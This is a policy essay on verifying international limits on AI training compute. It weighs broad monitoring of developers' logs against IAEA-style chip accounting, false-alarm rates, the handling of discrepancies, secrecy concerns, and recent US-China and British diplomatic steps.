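The log that makes broad monitoring useful would also be unusually valuable to thieves. It would list a developer's experiments with their code and datasets, and the size of later runs would suggest which ideas had worked. Dean and Larsen would publish only shares and a few project descriptions, leaving the rest with the company and its auditor. Competitors couldn't read the details in the published material, but a hacker could still steal them, and an auditor could take what they had learned to a job with a competitor.

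Customers' privacy is harder to reconcile with a complete audit. Some customers have zero-data-retention agreements, under which the developer promises not to keep their conversations. Dean and Larsen propose logging the number of tokens for these accounts but no transcripts. An auditor would then struggle to tell an ordinary customer from one doing AI research on the developer's behalf. In the slowdown example, customers use about 500,000 of the million chips. If a tenth of that use came under such agreements, the auditor could not read the work done on around 50,000 chips.

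A company could have an AI classifier label each conversation, then delete the conversation and keep only the label. Customers would have to trust the classifier, and the company would still be examining every conversation, even if it had promised not to store any. An auditor might do better to start with who owns an account and how much it is used, then ask for more only if those looked odd.

Government officials with access to the full logs could also learn what citizens asked an AI system, or use a company's research plans to favour its competitor. Using third-party auditors, as Lifland proposes, ideally with government support, could keep the logs from officials. But auditors with no legal powers would be in the position that Gyges criticises. A law could give auditors a right of access and forbid them to pass on anything except evidence of a violation, though a government determined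 to misuse the logs might change the law.

Companies and regulators would also argue about what counts as safety research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) uses an economic model to compare taking extra safety compute from customers with taking it from capabilities research. Moving compute from customers to safety early on reduces the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14%, depending on the probability assumed at full speed. Because the starting probabilities are assumptions, the results are useful mainly for comparing policies. They also show why a disclosure should include customers' share of compute. Anthropic's 6% is a share of research compute alone, so a rise would not show whether customers had given up any compute.

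Gan finds that committing to fixed shares before anyone knows how safety technology will develop has little downside, unless safety work also advances capabilities. That exception may be common, since a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product. Dean and Larsen count all such work as capabilities research. Their rule is harder to abuse than a looser one, but under a tight cap it would discourage companies from doing commercially useful safety research.

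## Comparing a narrow set with broad monitoring

A verifier who reads a developer's logs and interviews its staff can notice things a chip count would miss. But each extra kind of information takes work to check, brings its own false alarms, and exposes something the developer or its government would rather keep private.

### Inspectors and equipment

IAEA inspectors spent over 14,000 calendar days at nuclear sites in 2023, according to Nuclear Engineering International. That is about 38 inspectors on an average day, or eleven days a year for each of the roughly 1,300 sites. The total excludes the analysts and laboratory staff who work on what the inspectors bring back, but it is still small for a worldwide system, which covers 192 states according to Madden's *IAEA's non-proliferation safeguards and industry's role*. The IAEA expects its workload to keep growing as more countries turn to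 nuclear power.

The IAEA limits the number of visits by ranking the routes to a weapon. Its *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) separates routes that a state could complete within two years from those that would take two to five years or longer. The agency gives the most attention to short routes through sensitive material, such as separated plutonium. To make the time estimates consistent, experts from 13 countries, including Russia and the United States, helped define a model secret plant with standard processing times. By mid-2025 the agency had applied the method to 45 states, and for almost all of them the expected number of field visits stayed the same or fell.

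Negotiators on AI could similarly agree on a hypothetical secret data centre to use as a reference, and on how long it would need to finish a prohibited training run. They would have less room than the IAEA to relax checks on slow routes, because even a violator with only 4,000 H100s could finish a run of 10^26 FLOP in about two years, and the IAEA's most urgent category includes routes that take that long.

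The number of sites looks manageable. Between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide are large enough for 10,000 H100s, based on Koopmanschap and Barten's figures, though not all of them do AI work. Visiting each one for eleven days a year would take between 3,700 and 14,600 days in total.

Counting the chips could take about as long again. Suppose the world's 20 million H100-equivalents were divided into twenty fleets of a million chips. Checking each fleet for 800 missing chips, when the records contain a few honest mistakes, would take 14,400 person-days, about as much as all the IAEA's field time in 2023. Checking for 29,000 missing chips, when the records are perfect, would take 60 person-days.

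Equipment would probably cost more than inspectors. At an assumed price of $25,000 per chip, a fleet of one million chips costs $25 billion. Even if network taps and sealed computers added only 1%, they would cost $250 million.

Broad monitoring need not take more people than the IAEA's fieldwork, because there are few frontier developers. Two and a half full-time staff at each of five companies, as many as METR had at Anthropic, would take about 3,250 person-days a year, less than a quarter of the IAEA's field time. But METR's team was mainly answering one question, and auditing every workload would take far more work, even if AI classifiers did most of the sorting.

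### Which IAEA tools could transfer soonest

Krawec looked for AI counterparts, in both model development and compute, to each of the IAEA's 24 tools for evaluating states. The review considers how complex each tool would be to build, whether one country or organisation could act alone, who would be willing to use it, and whether it could be ready within a year. It discusses three tools in detail.

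| IAEA tool | AI counterpart | Feasibility | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Source Information System | A database of model releases, research papers, patents, news and chip shipments | High | Researchers could build it without anyone's permission |
| Voluntary Reporting Scheme | Developers publish extra information, such as summaries of compute use and reports of misuse | Medium | Companies have to agree |
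| Physical inventory listing | A confidential, itemised list of the hardware in each data centre | Low | A central body needs the power to demand it |

Krawec rated each tool by how easily it could be introduced, not by how much it would prove. On that measure, the tool closest to material accountancy comes last, which is a difficulty for anyone who wants to begin by counting chips. The IAEA's open-source system collects new items twice a day and tags them by country and subject. Analysts then spend between five minutes and an hour a day confirming or discarding entries. A similar system for monitoring AI developers would be cheap and useful, but it could not show that a developer's list of chips was complete.

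The low rating for inventories is also based on the assumption that an international body would collect them. No such body exists, but a national regulator could require the same lists under national law. A purely American register would cover most of the world's AI computing capacity. Other governments would have to trust the register until their own inspectors could check it, but the chips would already be numbered and their sales recorded.

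Voluntary reporting falls between these two. Developers have published system cards, which describe a model's abilities and risks, since 2019. Krawec suggests that the threat of legislation could persuade them to include more information in these cards. This seems plausible, but a company that reports voluntarily can stop when the figures become embarrassing.

Krawec recommends using all three kinds of source together, because the IAEA gains much of its confidence by comparing states' reports with inspectors' findings and public information.

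### How extra indicators cause false alarms

Comparing sources can also produce many apparent contradictions. Suppose a verifier checks a developer every week, and each indicator has a 1% chance of raising a false alarm. Five indicators, such as power use and network traffic, bear directly on prohibited training, and each has a 75% chance of raising an alarm in a week when such training takes place. A broader system adds 45 indicators, such as job advertisements and staff travel, that the training does not affect. All the errors are independent.

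| When the verifier opens an inquiry | False inquiries per year | Chance of catching the violation in a given week |
|---|---|---|
| Any of 5 indicators raises an alarm | 2.5 | 99.9% |
| At least 2 of 5 do | 0.05 | 98% |
| Any of 50 does | 21 | 99.9% |
| At least 2 of 50 do | 4.6 | 99% |

With 50 indicators and no requirement for confirmation, the verifier would open a false inquiry in two weeks out of five. To bring that rate back to 5% of weeks, it would have to make each indicator less sensitive, cutting its false alarm rate to 0.1%. If the errors are normally distributed, each indicator's chance of detecting a real violation would then fall from 75% to 46%.

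Requiring two of the five relevant indicators to agree works much better. The verifier would open a false inquiry about once in twenty years and still catch the violation in 98% of the weeks when it took place. If a violation occurs in one week out of a thousand, an alarm from one of these indicators has only a 7% chance of being genuine, but the chance rises to 85% if a second indicator also raises an alarm.

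The example understates the value of broad monitoring by treating the extra indicators as useless. Some would reveal other violations, such as secret research on permitted chips, and many would help explain an alarm. A verifier could collect this information, or keep the right to request it, without opening an inquiry into every oddity.

Requiring two indicators to agree also works less well when one fault can affect several of them. A cooling failure that makes chips slow down and restart, for example, would disturb power readings, network traffic and chip telemetry together. If all five indicators always gave false alarms together, the rule would still lead to a false inquiry in 1% of weeks, ten times as often as if their errors were independent. It is therefore better to compare records that different organisations keep. A developer's job log, its cloud company's bill and the power company's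 meter go wrong for different reasons, and a cheat would have to falsify all three consistently.

### Resolving a discrepancy

When IAEA inspectors find a discrepancy, they ask the state to explain it. They may repeat the measurement or take new samples, then ask for access to other places. If the matter is still unresolved, the director general reports it to the Board of Governors.

These steps can fail to settle the facts. IAEA inspectors found man-made uranium particles at three undeclared locations in Iran and asked for explanations, but saw no point in visiting a fourth that had already been cleared and levelled (IAEA, 2025). The IAEA later concluded that the three had been part of a secret nuclear programme until the early 2000s, but it could not determine whether the material was still outside safeguards. A state can also block the process by refusing access. In a resolution on Iran,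 the IAEA Board (2026) treated the long lack of access to enriched uranium as a compliance matter in itself. An AI agreement would need a similar rule, or an operator could avoid blame by keeping inspectors out.

The IAEA can decline to clear a state without accusing it of a violation. According to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026), the agency drew its broader conclusion, that all nuclear material is in peaceful use, for 75 states in 2025. It was still evaluating 63 others that had both a comprehensive agreement and an Additional Protocol. The agency withheld the broader conclusion for Ukraine because the war prevented inspectors from verifying some declared material, but it found no sign of a proliferation concern. An AI verifier could likewise report, without accusing the operator of cheating, that it was unable to confirm compliance at a data centre.

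Checks on computation would often need such an outcome, because a record can fail a check when no one has cheated. A cosmic ray can flip a bit in a stored record, so that the record no longer matches its hash, the fingerprint given to the verifier. Inspection software can also misjudge a legitimate job. Suppose such faults affect one record in 10,000. In the earlier example, finding a small prohibited run spread over a year took about 16,000 checks. In a sample that size, an honest operator would average 1.6 failures and a cheating operator 4.6.

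If a single failure counted as a violation, four out of five honest operators would fail the inspection. If the agreement excused up to four failures, only about 2% of honest operators would fail the inspection, but about half of the cheaters would pass. Larger samples would separate the two groups better, and inspectors can also investigate each failure.

They could follow much the same steps as the IAEA:

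1. The operator explains the failure and produces a backup copy of the record.
2. Inspectors re-run the job on different machines. If the results now match, the fault was probably in the first re-run.
3. Inspectors check neighbouring records and, if necessary, the servers. Failures confined to one server suggest broken hardware, whereas failures confined to one project are more suspicious.
4. If the operator cannot explain the pattern or refuses access, the verifier refers the case to the governments that made the agreement.

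The two sides would have to test the equipment beforehand and agree on a normal fault rate. Otherwise, a cheat could blame every failure on the hardware, and a hostile government could present every fault as proof of cheating.

All this has to happen before the run ends and somebody copies the model. Daley therefore wants a rapid challenge process and graduated penalties, from extra inspections to the suspension of market access. An agreement could also require an operator to stop using the affected chips during an inquiry. An honest company might accept such a stoppage once in twenty years, but not in two out of every five weeks.

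It is also unclear who would judge an unresolved case. The IAEA has a board of 35 governments, but an agreement between only the United States and China would have no neutral majority. Daley proposes a technical office run by both governments, which would have to agree in advance on what counted as a significant breach and what the consequences would be. That would make it harder for either side to change the standard later, but neither could outvote the other.

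### Secrets revealed by a few numbers

Targeted indicators usually expose less than broad monitoring, but they can still reveal secrets. Daley draws on the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who compare missiles in fixed silos with biotechnology. Silos are large, stay in one place and have few other uses, so another state can count them from a distance. A fermenter may be making beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and an inspector who goes in to find out may learn valuable commercial methods. A big AI cluster is as visible as a silo, but like a fermenter it can do both permitted and prohibited work.

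A rival could learn from a chip inventory how much computing power a country could mobilise in a crisis. Regular reports of total use might reveal how often a developer runs large experiments, and a record of broken chips would show how reliable its data centres were. An intelligence agency could combine these figures with satellite images, job advertisements and scientific papers. It could also store them and reanalyse them years later with better AI, so the inspected state would struggle to know how much it is revealing.

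Daley describes a possible vicious circle. A state that fears spying restricts what inspectors can see, which makes the other side less certain that the state is complying. Opponents of the agreement use that uncertainty to demand more access, which increases the fear of spying. Better AI analysis does not necessarily help, because tools that can find violations in limited data can also find secrets in it.

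Daley's remedy is to separate the verifier's answer from the evidence behind it, so that the inspected party can check what information the verifier collected, kept and passed on. Dong's *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, published by Tsinghua University in Beijing, similarly argues for tamper-evident records of which model ran, which tools it used and what it did. Dong says cryptography can already prove that something happened without revealing the model's weights or data. Daley is more cautious and notes that nobody has shown that a whole monitoring system could protect its secrets from a hostile state.

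The IAEA also tells the public much less than it knows. In June, Australia asked for the public release of the annual safeguards statement and its background summary (Australian Embassy and Permanent Mission to the United Nations, Vienna, *The Safeguards Implementation Report for 2025*, 2026). An AI verifier could similarly publish its conclusions and keep the chip lists confidential, but outsiders would have to trust its judgement.

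Who verifies matters as much as how much information they see. An American company might let an American auditor read its research logs under a law that punishes leaks. The company would be much less willing to show them to a Chinese inspector, and its government certainly would be too. Broad monitoring therefore seems easier to achieve within one country than between rival countries, where the verifier may have to rely on chip counts and minimal verdicts on samples of work.

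Even within one country, companies can be reluctant to let competitors test their models. *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI nearly agreed earlier that year to stress-test each other's public models, which anyone could already use.

### Three inspections or seven

Even a small amount of access can be hard to agree on. In early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were disputing how many on-site inspections a year a nuclear test ban should allow. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had offered three, and Washington was asking for seven. Inspections were necessary because seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake.

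To illustrate the effect of the four extra inspections, suppose that seismologists recorded 20 suspicious tremors in a year and inspectors chose at random which ones to inspect.

| Secret tests among the 20 tremors | Chance of inspecting at least one test with 3 inspections | With 7 inspections |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 35% |
| 5 | 60% | 92% |

Seven inspections would have been clearly better than three, especially against a series of tests, but neither would have been enough to reliably detect a single test. As Daley says, each number reflected a political judgement about how much doubt a government could tolerate. The two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and treaty language, so a compromise on five inspections might not have produced a treaty. The agreement signed later that year left out underground tests, which needed the most intrusive checks.

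Technical arguments did not settle how much verification was enough. A state could muffle a nuclear test by setting it off in a large underground cavity, though how practical this was depended on geology and engineering. Opponents of a test ban stressed how well the method might work, while supporters stressed how difficult it would be and what would happen to a state that got caught. Negotiators on AI could have much the same argument about hiding a training run by spreading it over many small sites. They would do better to decide how large a hidden run they need to detect, how soon, and with what probability before arguing about particular methods.

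Joint testing can start before a treaty exists. An international group of scientific experts spent two decades developing methods that later became part of the monitoring system for the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty. AI negotiators can't wait that long, so Daley suggests short rounds of tests that measure what a system detects and what information it leaks.

Countries without leading AI companies could host some of this work. The Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust* argues that Australia has no frontier developer to favour and no frontier programme that could use a rival's secrets. Australia already hosts 21 monitoring stations for the test-ban treaty, the third most of any country, and has 160 data centres of all kinds where researchers could test power monitoring. The Lowy Institute concedes that China would not regard an American ally as neutral, so Australia might be more useful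 as a test site or as one member of a larger inspectorate than as a referee.

What a government will accept also depends on the subject of the rules. *Verification for International AI Governance* predicts severe political obstacles to detailed rules on mobile AI devices in sensitive areas such as weapons, and better prospects for rules on data centres. It also argues that early research could make future agreements easier by reducing their cost and the security worries they raise.

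### What governments have agreed so far

Governments often discussed AI safety in the second half of 2026, but few of their announcements included anything a verifier could check. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* notes that Beijing announced an AI dialogue as a formal outcome of the May summit between Presidents Trump and Xi, while Washington at first issued no matching statement. At that stage, even the existence of the talks was more a Chinese announcement than a shared commitment.

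By September both sides had gone further. They agreed to continue talking and proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security, according to Lim and Kok's *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (2026). In November, Brookings' *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?* (2026) described a formal dialogue and an emergency channel for incidents. Both are useful, but neither limits how much compute a developer may use or opens a data centre to inspectors. If no warning arrives through the channel, a government cannot tell whether there was no incident or the other side kept one quiet.

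Mistrust will make anything stronger difficult. ABC News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on US-China cooperation* (2026) reports that each government sees the other as the problem. Daley adds that a country that expects its lead in AI to bring a lasting advantage has little reason to give its rival early warning. Verification can reassure governments that already want a limit, but it can't make other governments want one.

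Researchers have gone into more detail than governments. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a joint paper published on 24 November, examines how the two countries could turn general aims into specific claims that an outsider could check. It discusses three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure, so it does not choose between inspecting developers and monitoring hardware. It also says that the methods vary in maturity and need more research and testing. Chinese and Western experts can evidently agree on an agenda, but the paper does not commit either government to anything.

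Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* reports that on 28 July leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the American government to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The request was for research and did not commit any of the developers to a limit.

Britain has proposed something closer to a general agreement. In the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), Andy Burnham calls for a "Manchester Compact" during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. It would rest on four "guardrails":

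- people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in;
- developers tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly;
- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks;
- the public can be confident that AI does good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The compact is so far only a British aim, and Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that it needs the United States and China to join. The compact's guardrails are closer to broad monitoring than to IAEA accounting. They mention neither chips nor training compute, and an expert would need considerable access to a developer to judge how well it was managing risk. Britain's AI Security Institute is due to publish proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. Those standards could make the third guardrail checkable by specifying what the experts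 may see, who appoints them and what happens if a company refuses.
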